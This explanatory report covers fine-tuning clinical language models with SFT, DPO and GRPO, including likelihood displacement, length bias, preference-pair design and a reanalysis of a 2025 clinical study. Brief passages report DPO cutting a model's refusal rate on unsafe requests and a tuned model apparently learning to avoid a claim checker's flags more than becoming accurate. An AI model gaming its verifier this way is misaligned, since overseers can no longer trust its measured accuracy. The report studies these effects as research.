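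Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this effect likelihood displacement. Several groups had already seen it, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report it. According to *DPO-Shift* (2025), it appears on test data as well as on the training pairs. In *ACPO* (2026), which trained models on images and text, the probability of the preferred answer rose at first and then fell, with a marked drop after step 1,000, so a developer who looks only at the start of a run could miss the decline.

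Razin and colleagues produced displacement with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but it went to variants such as lowercase "yes". This shift does not change the answer's meaning, but it could break clinic software that accepts only the exact label, though constrained decoding would prevent this.

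In their explanation, each word has a vector (a list of numbers), and the model scores the word by comparing that vector with its internal summary of the text so far. DPO pushes the summary in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. The vectors for "No" and "Never" have much in common, including their negative meaning, and the subtraction removes most of it. What remains may point towards an unrelated word, or even "Yes". The same problem arises with longer answers when the model's internal summaries of the two answers are similar.

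Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, focus more on Z. Cancelling Z reduces the computation DPO needs, but it also removes the only term that involves all the answers outside the pair, so nothing in the loss keeps their share of the probability steady. The two accounts are compatible, because the missing term allows displacement and similar answers make it worse.

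Displacement can make a model much less safe. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals. The model learned to prefer one refusal to the other, and some of the probability shifted to answers that complied.

Yet DPO often improves models, which means that much of the displacement must be harmless. Im and colleagues found that a few words account for a large part of the displacement. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most words' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5, while the word that fell furthest in each answer typically dropped by about 10. One unusual word can make an answer improbable without much effect on the rest of the model's writing. Displacement is more dangerous when only a few answers are correct. *A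 Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes this point about mathematics, where several studies found that DPO reduced performance. Drug doses and triage levels seem likely to carry the same risk.

### Repairs for displacement

One way to prevent this is to choose better preference pairs. Razin and colleagues scored each pair by how similar its two answers were inside the model. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the fall in refusals. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but the problem returned above that. A clinic with only a few hundred pairs would have too few left after discarding 85% of them, so it should aim for clear contrasts when it builds them. The number of characters that differed between the answers did not identify the harmful pairs. A more promising guide is whether the two answers recommend different actions, since pairs with one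 refusal and one compliant answer were generally safer than pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers.

Another repair adds an SFT term for the preferred answer to the DPO loss. In the example above, the term would penalise the drop in the probability of "today" from 0.20 to 0.01. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) found the term crucial for training on reasoning problems. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, it also stopped the fall in refusals, although filtering the pairs raised refusals more. It is probably the easiest repair for a clinic to try, because it needs no extra data.

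Im and colleagues instead penalise any change in the combined, length-adjusted probability of the two answers. Probability can then move from the rejected answer to the preferred one, but is less likely to shift to answers outside the pair. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they report relative gains of more than 20% on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a model to judge general answers, and more than 9% on general benchmarks. *ACPO* uses a different constraint, which keeps the preferred answer's probability roughly steady so that most of the change is in the rejected answer's probability. None of these experiments used clinical text.

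Whichever fix a clinic chooses, it should track the preferred answer's log-probability on held-out pairs throughout training rather than rely on a falling loss alone. This takes almost no extra work because the code that Rafailov and colleagues published already returns a separate reward for each answer.

### Length and style shortcuts

A model trained with DPO can learn any feature that distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones, including features that the graders didn't care about. Length is the best-documented example. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 2.8 billion weights on a public set of general conversations. The preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens, about 5% more than the rejected ones, which averaged 75.7. The DPO model's answers were about twice as long on average, and lower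 values of beta made them even longer.

The wordiness arises partly because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its words, so longer answers have more terms. If each word's log-probability rises by 0.05, a 40-word answer gains 2 and a 100-word answer gains 5. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) attributes the wordiness to comparing these unequal sums and proposes comparing equal-sized samples of words instead.

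Longer answers can also make DPO look better than it is, because language models used as judges tend to favour them. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), controlling for length reduced DPO's gain in win rate from 4.73 to 3.20 points for a model with 7 billion weights, and from 8.33 to 6.96 points for a 70-billion-weight version. Most of the improvement was therefore not due to length.

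Park and colleagues add a length term to the loss, which gives less weight to pairs in which the preferred answer is longer. Their models won close to 20% more often on conversations and 15% more often on summaries than ordinary DPO models whose answers were about as long. In *BA-DPO* (2026), which used human-labelled pairs, the same method removed 77% to 89% of the added length but overcorrected, leaving the model with a slight preference for shorter answers. The equal-sample method did worse in that study, producing longer answers than plain DPO. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) adjusts the loss in another way and reports better performance with answers 10% to 40% shorter. A clinic would have to test these methods on its own replies, since a longer answer may contain a necessary warning.

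DPO can also teach tone. In one of the pairs in OpenAI's guide, both replies ask a customer for an order number, but the preferred one is full of exclamation marks and emojis. A model trained on such pairs learns to sound cheerful because little else differs between the replies. A clinic could make tone the main lesson by accident. If physicians write the preferred drafts and a small model writes the rejected ones, DPO may teach the physicians' phrasing but leave the model's medical judgement much as it was, so a warm, well-written reply could still give dangerous advice.

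### A wider gap with few extra right answers

*MedLLM* (Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the gap can grow with little improvement in accuracy. The researchers trained a model with only 0.1 billion weights on general text, then on medical text, then with SFT on medical questions. For DPO, they paired each correct answer with each incorrect one and set beta to 0.1.

The average gap in log-probability between correct and incorrect answers grew by a factor of 5.2, from 0.1037 to 0.5403. Average accuracy on four sets of questions rose from 37.0% to 38.4%.

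| Question set | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (medical subjects) | 29.7% | 32.4% |
| PubMedQA | 57.9% | 58.2% |
| MedMCQA | 33.9% | 34.9% |
| MedQA | 26.6% | 28.1% |

The paper's text describes a slight fall on MMLU, but its results table shows this rise. Questions in MMLU, MedMCQA and MedQA have four options, so guessing would score 25%. Several gains are close in size to the variation between training runs, which was about one percentage point on MedQA and 1.8 on PubMedQA.

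Accuracy improves only when the model starts to rank the correct option above every wrong one. The score stays the same if the correct option already ranked first, or if it gains considerably but still ranks below a wrong one. Rahman and colleagues conclude that DPO sharpened distinctions the model could already make and supplied little new knowledge.

The "5.2 times" figure also makes the gap sound larger than it was. The gap started close to zero, and by the end a correct answer was typically about 1.7 times as probable as an incorrect one. On MedMCQA, the DPO loss on held-out pairs fell only to 0.6611, from the 0.693 of an unchanged model. A model this small may have had too little medical knowledge for DPO to build on, so the result doesn't show that DPO would do as little for a larger one. It does show why a clinic should judge DPO by the model's answers rather than by the gap.

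### GRPO and the choice between methods

GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that scores each answer against its group's average, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which used groups of 64 answers. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Training makes answers above the average more probable and those below it less so, while a penalty again keeps the model near a reference. For example, if a model answers the same triage message four times and is right once, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all four are right, or all wrong, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from that message. Comparing answers within a group avoids the need for a second large model to estimate expected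 rewards, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often takes far more samples per prompt. Physicians could not grade so many answers by hand, so GRPO needs a reward that software can compute. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), the reward is 1 for a match with a known answer and 0 otherwise, which would suit a Yes or No label. A drafted reply would need a trained reward model, which *DeepSeekMath* used, or a model judge, and training would then reinforce the scorer's mistakes. Displacement can also occur with GRPO. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) found that, in models that used search tools, correct answers became sharply less likely before training broke down.

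OpenAI's guide recommends SFT for fixed formats and for bringing out knowledge the model already has, and DPO where several answers are acceptable but people prefer some of them. It suggests reinforcement learning for complex tasks with a measurable result, provided the model already has some skill. The clinic would therefore start with SFT for the urgency label and consider DPO if the drafted replies still contain errors that physicians can recognise but a single reference answer can't convey.

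| Method | What it needs | What it costs | What tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Prompts with good reference answers | Least computation; experts' time to write or check answers | The model copies faults in the reference answers, and the loss treats a harmless alternative like a dangerous one |
| DPO | Preference pairs with clear contrasts, and usually an SFT model to start from | A further round of training, with two answers per prompt and probabilities from two models | The preferred answer becomes less likely, replies grow longer, or the model learns tone in place of judgement |
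| GRPO | Prompts, an automatic scorer, and a model that is sometimes right | Many new answers for every prompt, each of which needs a score | Groups with equal scores teach nothing, training reinforces scoring errors, and correct answers can become less likely |

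## Building the training examples and preference pairs

SFT and DPO both pass faults in their data on to the model, so the clinic's choice of examples and preference pairs is among its most important decisions.

### Four sources of SFT examples

The safest source of training answers is a clinician who writes them from the same input and instruction the model will receive. The clinician can leave out anything the input doesn't support. These examples teach the model the intended task, but they take expert time to write and cover only the situations someone thought to include.

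Real records cost much less, because clinicians have already written them. In *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) tuned LLaMA-65B, an early Meta model, on 499,286 patient messages and replies from Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The tuned model wrote short replies that sounded like the local doctors. Four primary care physicians rated replies to ten messages without knowing who or what had written them. They scored the model's replies about the same as the real replies, which they rated neutral on empathy and accuracy and not very useful as templates.

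The model also reproduced patterns from its training data that made sense only in their original setting. Some replies about prescriptions left out the drug's name, probably because the hospital's software had sent the patient those details separately. One reply suggested ciprofloxacin for traveller's diarrhoea, which the researchers considered out of date and attributed partly to doctors in the data who had departed from the guidelines. Another told a patient with a suspected bladder infection that the doctor had ordered a urine test. A doctor who wrote that in the records had presumably ordered the test, but the model had only generated the sentence. This reply ranked third out of 70 in the physicians' ratings.

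Records can also contain facts that the model never receives. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to turn an account of a hospital stay into instructions for the patient, using the clinicians' own instructions as reference answers. Reviewers counted 29 unsupported or incorrect statements before SFT and 57 after. Unsupported procedures rose from 2 to 11. The writing also became more fluent, which would make the errors harder to notice. A likely cause of the increase in errors is that the clinicians knew things about their patients that the account left out, so SFT taught the model to supply such details whether or not it had a source.

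Exam questions are plentiful and contain no patient data. Tran and Dang (2026), in *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training*, assembled 168,574 training examples from three public collections, mostly medical entrance exams from India. They trained on the written explanations, because training on the letter of the correct option teaches a model to guess letters. But patients' messages, unlike exam questions, often lack information needed to answer them. Clinicians at Vanderbilt often had to reply with a question, and exam material includes little practice in doing this.

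The last source of examples is another model. The Vanderbilt group had ChatGPT rewrite 5,000 doctors' replies from a public website to be warmer and more informative, then added them to the local data to tune a second model. Physicians rated its replies higher than the first model's on empathy, accuracy and usefulness. The replies were also about eight times as long, and one reviewer saw "perhaps too much empathy" in one of them. Untuned ChatGPT scored at least as well, so the second model may have improved largely by copying ChatGPT's manner. Training on another model's replies can also pass on gaps in that model's knowledge. ChatGPT's own replies to a patient with Covid did not mention the antiviral Paxlovid, which became available after ChatGPT's training data ended.

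### Checking the examples

*How to Design, Create, and Evaluate an Instruction-Tuning Dataset* (Nazar, Nazar and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial for clinicians, recommends judging each example by four criteria: the answer should be correct, complete and current; follow from the question and the instruction; be clear and suitably empathetic; and do no harm. It advises deleting harmful examples because wrong data can do lasting damage.

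Reviewers first practise on examples with known scores, then rate a sample independently. If their ratings differ too much, the clinic rewrites the rating instructions before they start on the full set. Two people should check each example in that set. Nazar and colleagues also advise recording the source of every example and the name of any AI model that helped to write it. When a guideline changes, the clinic can find the examples that relied on the old version and replace only those.

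Each model has a chat template, a particular layout of markers around the question and answer. When Tran and Dang accidentally used a generic layout, the loss on held-out examples was 0.15 higher, about 500 times the effect of the arithmetic faults they found, even though the training figures still looked normal. One way to catch this error is to print a few examples exactly as the model will receive them and compare them with the developer's template.

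### How many examples are enough

Published projects vary widely in the size of their datasets. The Illinois group had 280 labelled messages and the stroke project had 450 records, while Vanderbilt used nearly half a million replies. In the AlpaCare project, which the tutorial describes, clinicians curated 167 examples and GPT-4 expanded them to 52,000.

Nazar and colleagues say that fine-tuning usually needs at least a few thousand examples to bring visible gains, and that the best number for a model of a given size is unknown. Their advice is for models that must follow many kinds of medical instruction, while a clinic with one narrow task can start with hundreds of examples. They also expect that more high-quality data will always help, but the Vanderbilt results suggest that quality soon matters more than quantity. After training on almost 500,000 ordinary replies, the Vanderbilt model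 wrote ordinary replies, and training on 5,000 rewritten ones changed it considerably.

The clinic can test whether more training data would help by training on a quarter, half and all of its examples and scoring each version on held-out messages. If the last doubling barely improves the score, adding similar examples probably won't help much either. Rare cases, such as urgent messages, need separate attention because a random sample contains few of them.

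### Where the rejected answer comes from

For DPO, the clinic also needs a worse answer to each prompt. Every way of getting these answers can teach the model something useful, but the model may learn an easier pattern instead.

| Rejected answer | What the model can learn | Shortcut it can take |
|---|---|---|
| A random wrong option | To rank the right option above this one | Ruling out options that are obviously wrong |
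| A weaker model's answer | To avoid that model's mistakes | Recognising the better writer by tone or length |
| The tuned model's own answer | To avoid mistakes it really makes | Saying less, or satisfying the checking software |
| A draft that a clinician then edited | What clinicians correct | Adding details that the input doesn't contain |
| An accurate report altered to contain an error | That one particular fact matters | Spotting errors that no real report would contain |

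Random wrong options are the easiest to collect, though Rahman and colleagues gained little accuracy from them. A weaker model can supply rejected answers in bulk, but they all share its tendencies. A strong model can be asked to write bad answers, but their flaws can have little to do with medicine. For the medical model MediPhi, *A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data* (2025) used GPT-4o to write "marginally wrong" answers for 130,852 preference pairs. The software randomly picked one of twelve error types for each pair. These included factual and logical errors, but half of the types concerned form, such as wordiness, brevity, grammar and spelling. If all twelve came up equally often, about half of the pairs taught the model more about writing than about medicine.

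The model can generate both the preferred and the rejected answer in a pair. Seethakantha and colleagues used software to flag unsupported statements in the model's drafts and had the model revise them. They used each draft as the rejected answer and its revision as the preferred one. After DPO, the number of unsupported or incorrect statements fell from 29 to 15. Unsupported statements fell from 21 to 7, while statements that contradicted the source stayed at 8.

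A model trained this way may learn to avoid errors by making fewer claims. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026) guarded against this in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*. They sampled eight summaries per prompt from the same model, and a second model checked each claim against the patient's notes. They kept a pair only if one summary was clearly better supported and their claim counts differed by no more than six. This left 1,513 pairs from 72 patients.

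Even the checker's more confident warnings of a contradiction were right only about 29% of the time. But the errors partly averaged out over a whole summary, and rejected summaries averaged 4.8 flagged claims, against 0.5 for preferred ones. After DPO, the share of claims that the notes contradicted fell from 10.7% to 1.9% according to the same checker, but only from 11.6% to 6.4% according to GPT-4o. The model had probably learned to avoid the checker's flags as well as to be more accurate, so a clinic should test with a different checker from the one used to build the pairs. In 100 blinded comparisons, two researchers judged the tuned model more accurate 56 times and the original 18 times. SFT on the preferred summaries alone brought no improvement on the development set, so the improvement depended on the rejected summaries.

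Clinicians' edits to AI-drafted notes are appealing as training data because hospitals already collect them. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 real encounters in which clinicians had edited such notes. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's inputs did not support. Such additions may well be true, since the clinician may have examined the patient or phoned a relative, but a model that learns to make similar ones has to invent them.

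The researchers tested this with simulated edits, because real ones are not public. GPT-5.5 revised draft summaries of hospital stays to match what clinicians had written. SFT on these edits made Qwen-2.5-7B cover more of the facts that clinicians consider important, but its accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 out of 5. Reversing the unsupported edits before training restored the score to about 3.3 and kept nearly all the gain in coverage. Accuracy recovered less when Claude Opus 4.8 did the filtering instead of GPT-5.5. The experiment used SFT, but a preference pair made from an unfiltered edit would reward the same kind of unsupported claims.

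### Separating findings from wording

When DPO is used to train a model to write X-ray reports, differences in wording can easily outweigh differences in medical content. Developers often take the radiologist's report as the preferred answer and the model's as the rejected one. Suppose the radiologist wrote "No effusion. Heart size normal." and the model wrote "The cardiac silhouette is within normal limits. There is a small pleural effusion." The reports disagree only about the effusion (fluid around the lung), but almost every word differs, and the DPO loss adds up the differences over all the words.

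In *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) first use software to list the findings in each report, mark them as present or absent, and identify which ones the model invented, missed or wrongly reported as present or absent. GPT-4o then corrects these errors in the model's report and otherwise keeps its wording. In the example, the preferred report would become "The cardiac silhouette is within normal limits. There is no pleural effusion."

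On chest X-rays, the full method raised the F1 score for 14 kinds of abnormality from 0.63 to 0.65. With the radiologists' original reports as preferred answers, it reached 0.64, although the output shared slightly more words with real reports. When GPT-4o rewrote the reports without the list of findings, a simpler version of the method did worse than no preference training, so the rewriting needs checking too.

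Hu and colleagues also make rejected reports by inserting errors. They take findings that the model got right with low confidence and replace each with the model's next most likely option. They discard replacements that don't fit the rest of the sentence, because a model could learn to detect an absurd error without using the image. They also retrieve a similar X-ray for which the rejected report is correct, and reverse the preference for that image. This prevents the model from favouring whichever report sounds more normal. A clinic could do the same with two messages about calf pain, one after a long flight and one after a long run. The right reply to each would be the rejected answer for the other.

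Some preference pairs are built to teach tone. In *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems*, Tsai and Chen (2025) had a language model rewrite real doctors' replies to soothe anxious or frustrated patients while keeping the medical information. They used the rewrite as the preferred answer and the doctor's original as the rejected one. After DPO, a model with 1 billion weights scored 0.67 for emotional support, up from 0.54. SFT and prompting without training each reached 0.64. The DPO model's replies were also less similar to the doctors' originals than the SFT model's were. That doesn't prove they were less accurate, but these pairs do train the model away from replies that may have been medically sound.

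### A good pair and a bad pair

Suppose a hospital wants better discharge summaries, and one patient's notes show that he started apixaban, an anticoagulant that lowers the risk of stroke.

| | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Good pair | Admitted with new atrial fibrillation. Heart rate settled on metoprolol. Started apixaban 5 mg twice daily to prevent stroke. Cardiology review in two weeks. | Admitted with new atrial fibrillation. Heart rate settled on metoprolol. Cardiology review in two weeks. |
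| Bad pair | This 74-year-old man came to the emergency department with palpitations and had new atrial fibrillation. Over the next two days his heart rate settled on metoprolol, and he slept well and ate normally. He started apixaban 5 mg twice daily to prevent stroke. He will see cardiology in two weeks and looks forward to going home. | New atrial fibrillation, rate settled on metoprolol. Started apixaban 5 mg twice daily. Cardiology in two weeks. |

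In the good pair, the summaries differ only in that the rejected one leaves out the anticoagulant, which could lead to a stroke if the next doctor relies on it. In the bad pair, both summaries include the drug, and the preferred one is more than three times as long, though a busy doctor might well prefer the shorter, rejected one. A model trained on many pairs like the bad one learns to add details about sleep and appetite.

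The easiest way to make the good pair is to take a draft in which the model omitted apixaban and add the missing sentence. The pair then corrects an error the model actually makes, and the rest of the text stays in the model's own words. The notes must mention apixaban, because if the clinician knew about it only from a phone call, the pair would teach the model to add anticoagulants that the notes don't mention.

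Even the good pair differs slightly in length, because a summary with a missing fact is shorter. The hospital can balance this with pairs in which the rejected summary is longer because it lists a drug the patient never took. Nearly identical answers also carry some risk of displacement, though the difference in treatment these two summaries lead to should help.

### When clinicians disagree

Even trained reviewers often disagree. In data that Jeong, Byun and colleagues used, clinicians judged whether a patient's notes supported various claims, and they were unanimous on only about 64% of the claims. Some disagreements come from vague instructions. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026), a language model compared Med42's and Llama's summaries of 200 admissions on two questions, one about the supported facts each summary left out and one about the supported facts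 it added. Of the 135 admissions with a winner on both questions, 102 had a different winner on each. A physician asked only "Which is better?" has to decide whether omissions or additions matter more, and a colleague may decide differently.

Simple agreement rates can hide the problem. If two physicians each call 8% of messages urgent, they would agree on about 85% even if they chose at random, because most messages are routine. Cohen's kappa, one of the measures Nazar and colleagues suggest, corrects for this:

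kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two physicians agree on 93% of messages, kappa is only about 0.5, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

The clinic should keep every reviewer's label, with the reason and the version of the guidelines, and store the final decision separately. It should also let reviewers answer "no clear difference". When reviewers disagree, their reasons can show whether to correct a mistaken label or rewrite a vague guideline. Sometimes they disagree because doctors practice differently. For example, some treat a bladder infection by message, while others want to see the patient. The clinic then has to choose a policy or leave such cases out.

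Individual votes are useful in DPO as well. Suppose two of three physicians prefer the same answer. If the clinic enters only the majority view, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the answers widens, just as it would if all three had agreed. If it enters each vote as a separate pair, the loss is lowest when the model's implied probability that this answer is preferred is two thirds. At a beta of 0.1, this corresponds to a gap of about 7 in log-probability, measured relative to the reference model, and widening the gap further raises the loss.

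### Splitting the data by patient and date

Liu, Ni and colleagues split Vanderbilt's data by patient, with 72 patients for training, 8 for development and 20 for testing. The data held about five exchanges per patient. Had they instead sent 10% of exchanges to the test set at random, a patient with five exchanges would have had a 41% chance of appearing in both the training and test sets. The model could then have scored well by reusing details of that patient's conditions and medicines from training. The development patients are for choosing settings such as beta, so that the test patients stay unseen until the end.

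Splitting the data by date tests a model on messages written after its training data, which is how it will always be used. This matters because medicines, guidelines and clinic policies change. The Vanderbilt group trained on messages up to the end of February 2023 and took its test questions from the first week of March. A date split alone still allows the same patient to appear in both the training and test sets.

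The clinic can combine the two by assigning each patient to training or testing and then choosing a cut-off date. It trains on the training patients' earlier messages and tests on the test patients' later ones. This leaves some messages unused, so a small clinic may have to settle for the patient split and a smaller, later test set.

The data must be split into training and test sets before any rewriting or pairing. If GPT-4 paraphrases a test patient's message and the paraphrase ends up in the training set, the test case has leaked even though no two texts match. Every paraphrase, edited draft and preference pair should stay in the same set as the patient it came from. Documents used for retrieval should follow the same split, and the software must not be able to retrieve the answer from them. Liu, Ni and colleagues removed the final discharge summaries from the searchable notes because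 they contained the text the model had to write.

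## The 2025 study comparing SFT and DPO on four clinical tasks

DPO requires preference pairs, which SFT doesn't, so a clinic will want to know when making them is worth the effort. Savage and colleagues studied this question in a paper published in the Journal of Medical Internet Research in September 2025. They trained two small models on the same clinical tasks, first with SFT and then with DPO. They concluded that SFT alone is enough for simple tasks, while adding DPO improves performance on more complex ones. Their results show that the second round of training often helped, but not how much of the improvement came from DPO itself.

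### Models, tasks and data

The starting models were Meta's Llama3-8B-Instruct and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, both open models that already followed instructions. The researchers took their four tasks from a review of 519 studies, choosing the ones most likely to benefit from fine-tuning, so the results may be better than they would be for a typical medical task.

| Task | Training examples | Test examples | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
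|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urinary infection, or only white cells in the urine | 300 | 200 | A physician's diagnosis | The other diagnosis |
| Open-ended exam questions | 4,095 | 410 | The official answer | A random wrong option |
| Discharge notes condensed to two or three sentences | 4,500 | 300 | GPT-4's summary | Llama2-chat-7B's summary |
| Patient messages sorted by urgency, and by who should reply | 1,300 | 200 | One physician's label | The other label |

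GPT-4 wrote the urinary cases, and three physicians corrected them and made them more varied. The exam questions came from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions. The researchers kept the questions on diagnosis and treatment and removed the answer options, so the model had to write its own answer. The discharge notes were synthetic and came from a public collection.

Only the triage task used text from real patients. Savage personally labelled 2,400 de-identified messages from Stanford clinics, following written criteria. The study left out 600 of them because they were ambiguous or needed no reply. Software used in a clinic can't skip ambiguous messages, so triage there would be harder than in this test.

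SFT and DPO used the same prompts and preferred answers. The rejected answers were the only new data in the DPO stage.

### Training and grading

For each task, the researchers ran SFT with several settings and used a separate development set to pick the best model. They then ran DPO on that model, again with several settings, and picked the best model the same way. Finally, they compared the starting model, the best SFT model and the best DPO model on the test set.

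The researchers tried four learning rates, from 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻⁸. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the weights. For DPO they also tried betas of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Each run lasted 1,000 steps. They then looked for the step at which the error on held-out examples levelled off, and trained the model again for that many steps.

At least two physicians graded every exam answer, accepting any answer equivalent to the official one. They agreed 97.2% of the time, and a third physician settled the disagreements. GPT-4 graded the summaries from 1 to 5. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally good. Because the researchers made five comparisons, they counted a result as significant only if its p-value was below 0.01.

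### The results

The two p-value columns compare SFT with the starting model and DPO with SFT.

| Task and measure | Model | Starting model | SFT | DPO | p, SFT | p, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urinary infection, F1 | Llama3 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 | <0.001 | 0.55 |
| | Mistral | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.97 | <0.001 | >0.99 |
| Exam questions, accuracy | Llama3 | 7% | 28% | 36% | <0.001 | 0.003 |
| | Mistral | 22% | 33% | 40% | <0.001 | 0.004 |
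| Summaries, score out of 5 | Llama3 | 4.11 | 4.21 | 4.34 | 0.005 | <0.001 |
| | Mistral | 3.93 | 3.98 | 4.08 | 0.04 | <0.001 |
| Triage by staff member, F1 | Llama3 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.15 | <0.001 |
| | Mistral | 0.49 | 0.52 or 0.58 | 0.66 | >0.99 | <0.001 |
| Triage by urgency, F1 | Llama3 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.53 | <0.001 |
| | Mistral | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.05 | >0.99 |

On the urinary cases, SFT reached almost perfect scores with 300 training examples, which left DPO very little to improve. On the exam questions, DPO added about 33 correct answers out of 410 for Llama3 and 29 for Mistral, but the better model still got 60% of the questions wrong.

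Llama3's starting score of 7% is surprisingly low. The same model got 64.3% of the New England Journal of Medicine cases right in the study described earlier, though that was a different kind of test. Some of the early gain may have come from learning what sort of answer the graders expected. Savage and colleagues do not report trying to improve the starting models' prompts, so better prompts alone might have closed part of the gap on this and other tasks.

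The gains on summaries were statistically significant but small. DPO added 0.13 points for Llama3 and 0.10 for Mistral, on a five-point scale where both models already scored about 4.

### Missed emergencies in the urgency results

DPO much improved Llama3's F1 score for recognising urgent messages but did not improve Mistral's. An earlier version of the paper, *Fine Tuning Large Language Models for Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2024), gives more detail, reporting sensitivity (recall) and specificity (the share of non-urgent messages that the model correctly left unflagged).

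| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Average of the two | Reported F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3, starting model | 89% | 70% | 79.5% | 0.81 |
| Llama3, SFT | 76% | 69% | 72.5% | 0.79 |
| Llama3, DPO | 63% | 90% | 76.5% | 0.91 |
| Mistral, starting model | 63% | 85% | 74% | 0.88 |
| Mistral, SFT | 64% | 83% | 73.5% | 0.87 |
| Mistral, DPO | 76% | 78% | 77% | 0.85 |

The model with the highest F1 score had a sensitivity of 63%, so it missed more than a third of the urgent messages. Its reported F1 cannot be the score for finding urgent messages, because at that sensitivity the score could not exceed 0.77 even with no false alarms. All six reported scores match an F1 for finding *non-urgent* messages if about 17% of the test messages were urgent.

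That would be about 34 urgent messages out of 200. On this estimate, the untuned Llama3 missed about 4 of them, the SFT version 8 and the DPO version 13, but DPO cut false alarms from about 51 to 17. For Mistral, DPO reduced missed urgent messages from about 12 to 8 and raised false alarms from 28 to 37. A clinic that cares most about missed emergencies would therefore prefer the DPO version of Mistral to that of Llama3, even though Mistral supposedly gained nothing from DPO, and might well prefer the untuned Llama3 to both.

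Llama3 did improve by some measures. Its F1 for urgent messages, estimated in the same way, would be about 0.46 after SFT and 0.60 after DPO. But there were so few urgent messages that each one changes the sensitivity by about three percentage points, so none of these differences is a sound basis for choosing a method.

DPO's gain in choosing who should reply is more convincing. After SFT, the models sent nearly all messages to the medical assistant. Llama3 sent only 34% of the messages that needed a physician to a physician. DPO raised this sensitivity to 80%, while specificity fell less, from 99% to 84%. Mistral's sensitivity rose from 25% to 64%, and its specificity fell from 95% to 89%.

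However, DPO may partly have moved the models' cut-off between the two labels instead of improving their ability to tell the messages apart. A clinic can move the cut-off without any training, for example by sending a message to a physician whenever the model gives the physician label a probability above 20%. The study did not report an AUROC for each model, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

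### DPO or simply more training?

The DPO models went through SFT and then a second round of training with DPO. They also came from a wider search, which covered 12 combinations of settings (four learning rates and three betas), compared with four for SFT. The study did not test SFT models given a second round of SFT with the same amount of computing and the same number of attempts, so the extra training may explain some of the gains.

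The training logs make this a serious possibility. Savage and colleagues shared most of their models on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. The SFT run for Llama3 on the exam questions, on the page *MedQA_L3_1000steps_1e6rate_SFT*, used four examples per step for 1,000 steps, so the model saw almost all the training questions once. The error on held-out questions was almost flat from about step 700. But by then the training schedule had cut the learning rate to about a quarter of its peak, so the model may have stopped improving because its steps had become too small. An SFT run for Mistral, on the page *Summary4500_M2_1000steps_1e6rate_SFT*, covered about nine tenths of the summaries.

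Hugging Face's *MedQA_L3_1000steps_1e6rate_03beta_CSFTDPO* page records a DPO run that started from that SFT model for the exam questions. This may not be the run that produced the published score, but it shows what DPO changed. On held-out questions, the average log-probability of the correct answer rose from about −31.3 to −21.7, while that of the wrong answer barely moved, from −33.9 to −33.7. The gap widened because the correct answer became more likely, which is also what SFT is meant to achieve. SFT had evidently left a lot of room for improvement, and more SFT, or a higher learning rate, might have produced some of the same gain.

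The amount of SFT may also have differed between the simple and complex tasks. If every task used four examples per step, 1,000 steps would cover the 300 urinary cases about 13 times, the triage messages three times, and the exam questions and summaries roughly once. The final runs may have been shorter, but the task on which DPO added nothing was probably still the one on which SFT repeated each example most often. By comparison, *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* describes running SFT for ten passes, until the held-out error stopped falling, before starting DPO.

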